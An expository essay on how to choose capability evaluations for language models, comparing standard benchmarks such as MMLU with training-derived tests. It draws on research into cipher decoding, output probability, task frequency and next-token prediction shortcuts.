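# How to choose capability tests for AI systems: tests derived from the task versus standard benchmarks

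## The problem of choosing tests, and three ways to do it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Choosing one used to be fairly simple because most AI systems had a single job. A hospital that bought a program for reading X-rays could try it on X-rays. But people use a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, to summarize contracts, write code and do arithmetic, since almost any task can be written as a request. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) states that the possible tests are finite while the system's possible uses are not, so evaluators need a method for deciding which tests will be most informative.

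The choice of questions matters even within one test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions that became one of the most cited measures of language models. It has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law, according to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025). If the overall score is a plain average over questions, a model that gains ten percentage points in law and loses ten in chemistry answers about 146 more questions correctly, so its score rises. Law counts for more only because it has more questions, and there is no reason to think it is a better sign of general ability than chemistry.

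### How developers train a language model

Training has two phases. In pre-training, the first and much longer phase, the model learns next-token prediction from an enormous body of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The training distribution is the mix of text the model learns from, in which common kinds of text are well represented and rare kinds barely appear. In post-training, developers adjust the model further using instructions, people's preferences between answers, or rewards from a grader. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as next-token prediction accuracy in pre-training or a grader's reward in post-training.

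Many of the early experiments used GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company withheld nearly everything else, including how it put the dataset together, so outsiders who want to infer GPT-4's weaknesses from its training must rely on general knowledge of such systems. McCoy and colleagues think this knowledge is enough to make predictions.

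Two properties of the training text matter for those predictions. Task frequency is how often a task appears in the text (McCoy and colleagues also call this task probability). Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. If a model has to count the letters in a list, "30" is a more probable answer than "29" because people write 30 more often, though this makes no difference to someone who can count.

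### What a benchmark score can support

A standard benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers usually build one around tasks that people regard as signs of ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers, distinguishes three parts of a benchmark: the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, and the metric. In GSM8K, a well-known math benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The items are in effect a sample from a far larger set of possible questions.

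The value of a score from such a sample depends on two kinds of validity. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures the ability it is said to measure. Predictive validity is the degree to which its score predicts performance outside the test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

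Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, can also make a score unreliable, because the model may be repeating an answer from its training data. This can happen by accident. For example, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, had been mixed into GPT-4's training set, and left that benchmark out of its results.

### Three reasons to put an item in a test

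One way to choose tests is to start from a standard benchmark, such as MMLU. Students collected its questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, each chosen because it is important for some people to learn.

An evaluator chooses a training-derived test because an analysis of the system's training predicts where the system will do well or badly. McCoy and colleagues used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it appears on the internet over 100 times as often as a shift of 12, though the decoding procedure is the same. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence under a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly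 planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence under a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Hardly anyone needs to decode a shift of 12, but McCoy and colleagues tested it because their analysis predicted that the system would have trouble with it. They call this kind of analysis teleological, from the Greek *telos* (goal), because it predicts a system's behavior from the problem that its developers trained it to solve.

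The remaining option is a use-sampled test, which draws its items from the tasks or conversations that the system will handle in use. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses assignments based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. The term "task-derived test" covers both training-derived and use-sampled tests.

These approaches differ in why they include an item, though the finished tests can look much alike. Like a standard benchmark, GDPval is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and 220 of the tasks are public, so anyone can use it as one. The MMLU paper set out to measure what models learn in pre-training and argued that existing tests left most of it unexamined. However, it took its questions from exams for people.

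### Why exams for people became the standard

Some years before MMLU, Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?*, argued that school science and math exams could be a better test of AI than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Anyone can understand the questions, which range from looking up a fact to reasoning about an experiment. People have taken the same exams, so a machine's score can be compared with theirs. Clark and Etzioni also liked that exams are a natural sample of problems. A researcher who makes up questions about common sense is likely to fill the test with their own idea of it.

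Multiple-choice tests were also attractive because they are easy to mark. Hendrycks and colleagues considered tests in which the model writes freely, but decided against them because free writing is hard to grade and has no standard metric. With multiple choice, the evaluator only has to check which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability.

Standard benchmarks also produce scores that a reader with no technical background can understand and use to rank models. On MMLU, untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, using educated guesses where exam statistics were missing. GPT-3, the best-known large model of 2020, scored 43.9%. OpenAI later reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on exams designed for people. It scored 700 out of 800 on SAT Math, at about the 89th percentile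 of human test takers, and placed around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had placed around the bottom 10%.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal explanation of why a few dozen questions can tell us much about a person's understanding. Let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as the haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each string in X as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of strings S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\* itself. Keystones can be small because F_h is small and orderly. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so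 one good question exposes the mistake.

All of this would carry over to language models if the set of interpretations open to them were the same as F_h, but that can't be assumed. If models can misunderstand in ways that people do not, a model may pass the whole keystone and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, with a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of the tasks that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified roughly 27% of the examples they were given, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

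That is a large gap, but the comparison with people assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, and many students can define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write a passable one. Developers have also since replaced all seven models with stronger ones. Neither objection changes the logical point that an exam is a valid test for people because of how people go wrong, and someone has to check whether a model goes wrong in the same ways.

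### What exams for people can hide

This worry predates the current systems. Davis (2016), in *How to Write Science Questions that Are Easy for People and Hard for Computers*, pointed out that exam writers aim for what people find hard, and so leave much of what computers find hard untested. For example, no exam tests whether someone knows that a watermelon can't be folded to fit into a bag. Clark and Etzioni replied that exams test such knowledge indirectly. In one of their questions, a student puts one plant near a sunny window and another in a dark room, and identifying what the experiment is about requires knowing that a plant near a window gets light. Their reply is fair for the questions they examined, but they claim it only for some questions, and it addresses only a gap that critics had already noticed.

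McCoy and colleagues are concerned with gaps that nobody has thought of. They picture the properties of people and the properties of language models as two overlapping circles. Tests written for people mostly reveal the properties that a model shares with people, and miss the weaknesses peculiar to the model. This is partly because many questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. A correct answer looks human even when a model gives it, and the test's author has prepared only for the mistakes that people make. A low score doesn't help much either, because the evaluator can always interpret it as the score of a weaker student, though it may be better to conclude that the model is not like a student at all.

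Sühr and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory of psychological testing, which requires a test to have "measurement invariance" before anyone uses it to compare two groups. If X is the answer to a test item, ξ the underlying trait, g the group and F the distribution of answers, then F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ). Among individuals with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers should not depend on the group. Unless someone has shown this for people and language models, a model's percentile among human test takers does not have its usual meaning. Sühr and colleagues also note that claims about what these benchmarks measure have grown. The MMLU paper described the benchmark as a measure of knowledge from pre-training, and the paper on a successor, MMLU-Pro, later described it as a measure of general intelligence.

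A human exam can still reveal some of a model's oddities. GPT-3's scores on MMLU ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, a spread hidden by its average of 43.9%. The low marks in mathematics led Hendrycks and colleagues to probe further, and they found that GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of operations and then complete "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) lists the reliance on human tests among five habits of treating models like people, and recommends that researchers add other kinds of test and keep the human ones.

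McCoy and colleagues place the practice they criticize in a broader category, desideratum-focused evaluation, in which the evaluator starts from what we want a system to do, whatever the system is, and tests for that. Exams for people fit this definition. So do most use-sampled tests, because the work we want done does not depend on how the system was built. McCoy and colleagues call such tests necessary, but they want an analysis of the system's training to inform them.

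### When one test has missed what another found

To show that one way of choosing tests catches failures that another misses, an evaluator needs to run the same model on both test sets and find a failure that appears in one set's results but leaves no sign in the other's score.

Comparisons between test results often fail because the results come from different versions of a model. The contrast between GPT-4's SAT result and its trouble with ciphers is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI's exam scores came from its post-trained model, while its MMLU score came from the base model before post-training. McCoy and colleagues tested a later snapshot, gpt-4-0613, and remark that the chat version of GPT-4 seemed much better than theirs at reversing a list of words.

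A law exam contains no ciphers, so a good mark in law is no evidence either way about a model's ability to decode them. Every finite test has such gaps. A more serious problem arises when a test covers an ability and still gives a misleading picture of it. McCoy and colleagues imagine a benchmark for the shift-13 cipher built in the obvious way, by encrypting sentences from ordinary text. Improbable sentences hardly occur in ordinary text, so the benchmark would not reveal that the model does worse on them. Their own figures weaken the example a little. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences and 13% of improbable ones. A score of 51% would have been enough to show that GPT-4 had not mastered the cipher, but not that it did much worse on improbable sentences.

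The same criterion applies to findings from standard benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English Language, somewhere between the 14th and 44th percentiles. It would not have been obvious beforehand that a system trained to predict text would do poorly in English.

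## Theory: predicting failures from next-token prediction

Teleological analysis starts from the problem that shaped a system and works out where the system should do well or badly. Biologists have long reasoned about animals this way. Some birds bury seeds and return for them months later, so a biologist would expect them to have a good memory for places. McCoy and colleagues cite Balda and Kamil (1989), who found that Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, did better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, a related species that depends much less on stored seeds. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have chosen the test and predicted the result.

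### From a training problem to a test

The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1990 that the problem a mind solves has three parts: the mind's goal, the environment where it pursues that goal, and its computational limits. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024, the journal version of their 2023 paper), McCoy, Yao and colleagues match these to a machine learning system's training task, training distribution and architecture. For a standard language model, the task is next-token prediction, the distribution is internet text, and the architecture is a transformer, a type of neural network.

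The next step is to look for places where people use the system for a task other than the one that shaped it. The mammalian body, for example, evolved for walking on four legs, and walking on two contributes to back pain. A taste for fatty food was useful when such food was scarce, but it does harm where such food is plentiful. Architecture can also cause problems, as when the optic nerve leaves a blind spot where it exits the retina. Asking a language model to decode a cipher or add up a bill is a change of task, because its pre-training rewarded only the prediction of text.

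The evaluator then makes a comparative prediction, such as "for language models, X is harder than Y." X and Y should differ in the property that the analysis picks out and in as little else as possible. Cipher shifts of 12 and 13 make a good pair because a person who can decode one can decode the other. The comparison is fair as long as both conditions use the same prompt, so the evaluator doesn't have to settle which prompt is best. This matters because chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, can raise accuracy a great deal. The comparison can't reveal a difference if the model scores 100% on both conditions or 0% on both. McCoy and colleagues left out two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, because they scored 0% on most of the tasks.

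A prediction is especially useful when it contradicts common sense. Teleological analysis suggests that the difficulty of counting a list depends on how often people write the number of items in it. A list of 100 items may therefore be easier to count than a list of 59, though most people would expect the longer list to be harder. McCoy and colleagues later found that the list of 100 was easier.

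None of these steps requires access to the model. Other ways of finding failures use the model's internal numbers or a record of its answers, whereas McCoy and colleagues' method uses information about how the model was trained. The less a company reveals about training, the less specific the predictions can be.

### Why the probability of the answer should matter

The central prediction is that a model will do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. McCoy and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule. They treat the model as looking for the output with the highest probability given the input, P(output | input). Bayes' rule rewrites this as:

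P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so it can't affect which one ranks highest. The best output is therefore the one that maximizes P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor, the likelihood, is how probable the input would be if that output were correct. The second factor, the prior, is the output probability.

A message encoded in the shift-13 cipher (rot-13) has exactly one correct decoding. The true likelihood is zero for every other sentence, so the prior should make no difference. But neural networks rarely produce probabilities of exactly zero or one. If a wrong answer has even a small likelihood, a high enough prior can make it more probable than the correct one.

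For example, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the coded form of "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." The model wrote "changed" instead of "chanted." The two words differ by one letter in the cipher ("punatrq" and "punagrq"), and people are much more likely to write about names being changed for security reasons. This table uses invented numbers to show how such an error can arise.

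| Candidate answer | Likelihood | Prior | Likelihood × prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chanted" (correct) | 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| "changed" (near miss) | 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The near miss ends up about 11 times as probable as the correct answer. With equal priors, the correct answer would be 90 times as probable as the near miss, so the near miss is more probable only when its prior is more than 90 times that of the correct answer. The effect should fade as a model gets better at the cipher. If the likelihood of the near miss fell to 0.000001, the correct answer would be 900 times as probable as the near miss, despite its much lower prior.

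At the other extreme, a model that can't read the cipher at all would give every sentence roughly the same likelihood, so its answer should simply be a probable sentence. GPT-4 did something like this with a shift of 10. The message was about a university professor who had founded a newspaper, and GPT-4 decoded it as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be."

Bayes' rule holds for any set of probabilities, so it can't predict these errors by itself. Predicting them also requires assuming that the model estimates the prior well and the likelihood poorly. This is plausible for ciphers, because a model learns from a lot of ordinary English and very little coded text. It is less plausible for tasks with many training examples, such as translation between two widely spoken languages, so the effect should be smaller there.

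McCoy and colleagues expect a language model's answers to look as if the model had calculated a likelihood and a prior and multiplied them, but they don't claim that it actually does this. Their analysis is at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves and leaves open the steps it uses. The derivation could therefore predict a model's errors well even if nothing inside the model resembles it.

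### Rare tasks and rare inputs

A model should make more errors when its estimate of the likelihood is less reliable. The estimate will be poor for a task the model has seen few examples of, so the model should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones. For example, multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 should be easier than multiplying it by 7/5 and adding 31, because the first calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the internet.

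The same reasoning applies to individual inputs. A model has probably seen the coded form of "time" more often than the coded form of "emit," so it may be better at encoding "time," though both words have the same letters. But McCoy and colleagues expect input probability to matter less than the other two factors, because a model that has learned a general rule can apply it to an input it has never seen, and neural networks usually do well on new examples that resemble old ones. A rare input causes serious trouble only when the answer depends on having seen that particular input before. For example, no rule lets a model work out a person's date of birth from their name.

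Output probability, by contrast, can influence the answer whenever the model is at all uncertain, which is most of the time. Task frequency should also have a fairly reliable effect, because neural networks generalize less easily to a new task than to new examples of a familiar one.

The theory is easier to test because it predicts which effects will be larger. Many theories predict that rare things will be harder, but fewer predict that rare inputs will usually reduce accuracy only a little and will reduce it a lot on questions about birthdays. McCoy and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They also acknowledge that next-token prediction may not be the only cause. Any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of a sentence, and any system that learns from statistics would probably be sensitive to the frequency of a task. Their results therefore support using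 the analysis to choose tests more strongly than they support the claim that next-token prediction in particular causes the failures.

### What a sample of ordinary messages would miss

A test of the shift-13 cipher built from a sample of ordinary text can hide a serious weakness, because improbable sentences are rare in such text. As an invented example, suppose a model decodes 95% of ordinary sentences and 55% of improbable ones, and one sentence in a hundred is improbable. Its expected score would be 94.6%, which would not reveal that the model fails on almost half of the improbable sentences. A larger sample would not change the expected score.

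The evaluator could find the weakness by scoring the improbable sentences separately, but would first need a reason to. McCoy and colleagues compare this to writing unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on their code. A careful programmer might check that a decoder handles punctuation and letters that wrap around the end of the alphabet. They might never think to test it on unlikely sentences, because a sentence's probability makes no difference to an ordinary program.

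If improbable sentences make up 1% of use, then 94.6% is an accurate forecast of how often the model will succeed, and some users need nothing more. But the rare messages may be the important ones. A password or an unfamiliar surname is improbable text, and people may encode a message precisely because it contains one. The mix of messages can also change after the test. These are good reasons to add improbable sentences to the sample and score them separately, but not to discard the sample.

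### A shortcut learned from correct answers

The failures discussed so far occur because the model has seen too few examples of something in training. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that next-token training can fail even when the model gets many examples of the exact task it will face.

They first set aside an older criticism of language models, which is that mistakes can pile up because a model builds on the tokens it has already written. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has a more than 86% chance of containing an error. But the model may still have learned a good plan that it sometimes fails to carry out, and a program that caught its errors and let it go back could correct the answer.

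Bachmann and Nagarajan study a problem that arises earlier, during training. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of an answer from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. Those correct tokens can reveal the rest of the answer.

Their task is to find a path through a set of numbered points. Several paths lead out from a central point and never meet again. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, a starting point at the center and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path between them. Suppose one path runs 5, 8, 2, 6 and another runs 5, 3, 9, 4. If the start is 5 and the goal is 4, the answer is 5, 3, 9, 4. The only decision is whether to go from 5 to 8 or to 3, and working backwards makes it easy because only one path leads back from 4.

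Under teacher forcing, however, the model is given "5, 3" when it learns to predict 9. It can find the link that begins with 3 and copy the other end, without using the goal. The same shortcut works for the points that follow. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Once the model has learned the cheat, only the first choice can still train it to work backwards, and a single token provides a weak training signal. If working backwards takes l steps and the model could use any of C operations at each step, there are C^l possible procedures. A procedure with one wrong step generally gives the wrong first point, so training doesn't reward the model for getting most of the steps right. With 10 possible operations and 5 steps, the model would have to search through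 100,000 procedures.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a larger pre-trained one called GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They used 200,000 training examples and tested the models on new graphs of the same size and shape. The models did no better than guessing. They were right between 48% and 50% of the time with two paths to choose from, about 20% with five, and between 8% and 10% with ten.

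Further experiments support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random first point, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was graphs with 20 paths, where the models fit even the training data poorly. Models that learned to write the path backwards, which made every step easy, were nearly always right on graphs with up to ten paths. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the correct earlier tokens with dummy tokens, which makes the cheat impossible. GPT-2 Large then solved four of the six kinds of graph, the small transformer solved only the simplest, and Mamba solved none. The researchers found a milder form of the problem in three-digit addition, which a small transformer learned from fewer examples if it wrote the digits of the sum in reverse.

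An evaluator using this theory would predict that models will have trouble when the beginning of an answer depends on something that comes later. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might fail to learn how to plan a plot twist, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that they have not shown the failure in very large models, and that it may not affect ordinary writing.

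Later work has narrowed the claim considerably. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced the failure in small transformers, even with graphs of only nine points, and found several ways to avoid it. One was to hide or replace some of the correct earlier tokens during training, a common technique that still counts as next-token prediction with teacher forcing. Frydenlund concluded that the general claim against next-token prediction and the conjecture about stories are "unfounded, or at least extremely limited." On this account, the cheat is only part of the difficulty, and the model lacks a chance to learn the task in smaller pieces. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) also keeps standard teacher forcing, but adds a hint to the training examples about a point further along the path. Models trained this way could solve longer graphs,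 in one case with hints they had generated themselves.

These results show that next-token prediction can learn the task, but not that a model trained in the usual way on the original examples would have learned it. Frydenlund's methods also worked less well as the graphs grew. The results are still consistent with a weaker prediction, that a model may do badly if it has to commit to an answer before working it out and its training examples never showed the work first.

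McCoy and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a puzzle in which a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together, and the pen costs $2 less than the pencil. GPT-4 said the pen costs $1.25 when asked for the price before the explanation, but correctly answered 25 cents when asked for the explanation first. They attribute the error to the model's inability to revise what it has already written. This is a single puzzle and an old model, but it shows why an evaluator might test the same question in both orders.

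### How far to trust the predictions

Explanations from purpose are easy to invent once the result is known. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a similar complaint about evolutionary explanations in 1979, and McCoy and colleagues cite them when warning that teleological explanations can mislead. An analysis of a language model doesn't help in choosing tests if it could explain either a high or a low score. For example, one could explain GPT-4's low mark in Advanced Placement English by saying that essays need planning, which next-token prediction doesn't teach. If the mark had been high, one could have attributed it to the model's extensive practice at predicting text.

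The best protection against explanations made up after the fact is to write the prediction down before running the test. The 2023 paper stated its predictions and results together, so readers have to trust that the predictions came first. It covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the 2024 version also tested the published predictions on Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The effect of output probability appeared in nearly every case, which is much harder to dismiss as an after-the-fact explanation.

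The prediction about input probability is weaker in this respect. McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare inputs will sometimes cause trouble, so both an effect and the lack of one are consistent with their view. They did report some results opposite to the predicted effect. For instance, GPT-3.5 was slightly better at counting the words in lists of rare words than in lists of common ones, which they could not explain.

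A second problem is that developers now train these systems in other ways after pre-training. McCoy and colleagues left post-training for future work because pre-training takes much longer, and they conjectured that it therefore shapes the model more. But length is only a rough guide to influence, and a short phase that rewards correct answers could remove some weaknesses and create others. A full analysis would have to repeat the same steps for each phase of training, using that phase's objective and examples, and include any tools the model can use. McCoy and colleagues noticed that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks, as one would expect, since a short program can decode any shift cipher.

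Finally, McCoy and colleagues predict that some tasks are harder for a model, without claiming that any are impossible. A new model that decodes every shift perfectly would not refute them, because they expect a difference only where a model still makes mistakes. This is a reasonable position for a scientific theory, but a gap between 99.9% and 99.8% would confirm the prediction just as a gap between 51% and 13% does, and only the larger gap would matter to most users. An evaluator can use the theory to choose which two conditions to compare, but has to test the model they intend to use to find the size of the gap.

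## Experiments that vary how probable the task and the answer are

McCoy and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven tasks with five models. Developers have since replaced all five, so the scores don't describe current models, but they still show how large a weakness an ordinary test can miss.

Two of the tasks are the shift cipher and a keyboard cipher, which replaces each letter with its right-hand neighbor on a keyboard. In four others, the model translates into or out of Pig Latin, reverses a list of words, sorts a list, or swaps each "a," "an" or "the" with the word before it. The rest are counting, forming acronyms, multiplying three-digit numbers, applying a linear function and recalling birthdays.

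Nearly all of these tasks have a simple procedure that works for any words or numbers. McCoy and colleagues described each task in the prompt, included an example if the description might be ambiguous, and did no extra training.

### Ordinary, odd and shuffled sentences

To vary output probability, McCoy and colleagues made three sets of sentences. The high-probability set came from Global Voices, a news service. For the medium set, they used a language model called RoBERTa to replace some of the words with unlikely ones that still fit the grammar. For the low-probability set, they shuffled the words of the medium sentences, leaving the first and last in place. One sentence went through these versions:

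- High: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- Medium: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- Low: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

Most tasks used 100 examples per condition. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, provided the probability estimates, which only approximate the probabilities each tested model would assign.

The sets could also differ in ways other than probability. Unusual text might take more tokens to write, for example, and longer answers leave more room for mistakes. McCoy and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the chance of a correct answer. They generally included input and output length among those factors to separate the effects of length from those of probability.

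McCoy and colleagues gave all the models a spelling test, and the models could reliably spell their tokens. An inability to spell is therefore an unlikely explanation for their errors on ciphers, even though a language model receives tokens and not the individual letters that a cipher changes.

### What happened when the answer was improbable

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five of the comparisons.

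| Task | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% (probable answer) | 13% (improbable answer) |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% (probable answer) | 53% (improbable answer) |
| Swapping articles | 83% (probable answer) | 2% (improbable answer) |
| Encoding into Pig Latin | 42% (most common variant) | 23% (rare variant) |
| Encoding into rot-13 | 21% (probable input) | 11% (improbable input) |

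The reversal result is the most informative for someone choosing tests. GPT-4 would have scored 97% on a test made from ordinary sentences, and most evaluators would have concluded that it could reverse a list of words. But it failed on almost half of the improbable lists. This is better evidence for training-derived tests than the cipher result, because GPT-4 scored low on the cipher task even with ordinary sentences.

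McCoy and colleagues measured the effect of output probability on accuracy in five tasks. The effect was statistically significant for every model on every task, with two exceptions. Gemini 1.0 decoded none of the ciphers, so its accuracy on that task could not vary with output probability. Claude 3 showed no significant effect when forming acronyms.

A model might reasonably take a shuffled sentence for a garbled message and repair it, but McCoy and colleagues also encoded grammatical sentences in which they had changed a single word, such as one about names that "were chanted for security reasons." GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more probable original sentence more often than the correct one. Post-training may have contributed to this, since people tend to like having their apparent typos fixed, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of next-token prediction. Either way,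 the user gets a fluent sentence that differs from the one in the message, with nothing to signal the mistake.

The counting test used no strange sentences. Models counted lists of 1 to 100 words, and their accuracy often rose sharply at multiples of ten, which people write more often than the numbers around them. Small numbers are both more common and easier to count to, so McCoy and colleagues checked whether accuracy followed a number's frequency more closely than its size. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The absolute correlation with frequency was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.85 for Claude 3, compared with 0.70 and 0.66 for size. Frequency was the better predictor for every model except Llama 3. These differences are moderate, but together with the peaks at multiples of ten, they are hard to explain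 by difficulty alone.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy and colleagues studied task frequency by comparing common tasks with rare variants. They counted how often each shift cipher appears in C4, a large public collection of web text, and found shifts of 1, 3 and 13 most often. Tutorials often use a shift of 1 because it is the simplest, and a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these three shifts and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy still peaked at 13.

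Pig Latin allowed a finer comparison. It moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay," so "frog" becomes "ogfray." Versions differ on words that begin with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway," "anday," "andyay" or "andhay." In the Pile, another public collection of text, McCoy and colleagues found 68 cases of "way," 46 of "ay," 26 of "yay" and 8 of "hay." They also made up a version with "say," which never appeared there. The models tended to encode sentences more accurately in the more common versions, and the effect was significant for every model except Llama 3. The five versions treat most words identically, so none is likely to be much harder than the others.

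When models decoded Pig Latin, the effect was significant only for Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending may be easier than producing one.

McCoy and colleagues found similar gaps on other tasks. All five models were better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters. They were also better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, which the researchers estimate is 150 times rarer on the internet. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were much better at the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit than at a similar formula with no special use. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the formulas, and Gemini 1.0 did badly on both.

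### A weaker effect of the input

The probability of the input usually mattered less than the probability of the answer, as the theory predicted. McCoy and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the tasks. When a model encodes a sentence, the sentence is the input, and the answer looks like nonsense however ordinary the sentence was. GPT-4 encoded 21% of probable sentences and 11% of improbable ones in rot-13. With 100 sentences in each set, this difference is roughly two standard errors, close to what chance could produce. The difference between 51% and 13% in decoding is more than six standard errors.

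Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-3.5's performance on the same task, and it had little or no effect on most other tasks. The one large effect was on recalling the birthdays of public figures.

A later experiment suggests that these inputs may have been too easy to reveal the full effect. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked GPT-4o to encode 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of invented words. With a shift of 3, it correctly encoded 64% of the English texts and 4% of the invented ones. A model can't have seen the coded form of a newly invented word, but it may have seen the coded forms of many of the real words in the earlier experiment's shuffled sentences.

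Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to the model having memorized coded English words. That is plausible because GPT-4o encoded none of the English texts with shifts of 6 and 9, which are rarer. But 25 texts is a small sample, and invented words also break into tokens differently, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

### Would people do the same?

McCoy and colleagues did not test people on their tasks. Some of the pairs may not be equally hard for people either, since most of us would be slower to sort a list backwards or pick out second letters. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that people do better on tasks they have practiced and process probable sentences more easily. They suspect that people would show smaller gaps, because a person can follow an explicit procedure and keep track of it in working memory, but they have no data on this.

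The experiments therefore don't establish that these weaknesses are unique to language models. This matters for the claim that exams for people overlook how models differ from us, but it matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know where a model will fail, whether or not people fail there too.

A comparison with people would also have to be fair. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at grammar in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test items. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Researchers comparing people and models on ciphers would similarly have to decide whether the people may use pen and paper.

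### Would a better prompt remove the gap?

Millière and Rathkopf raise a more general objection to drawing conclusions from a model's failures. They distinguish performance, which is how closely a system's behavior meets the standard for a task, from competence, which is the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. Researchers accept that a model can pass a test without having the ability being tested, but they are slower to accept that a model can have the ability and still fail.

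Several things can cause a failure of this kind. The test may demand something beyond the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a model may do worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when a researcher checks which sentence it assigns the higher probability. The model may also be unable to do enough computation before it answers. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't solve many problems it could solve by writing out the steps. Finally, one process inside the model may interfere with another, as when memorized answers disrupt a general method the model has also learned.

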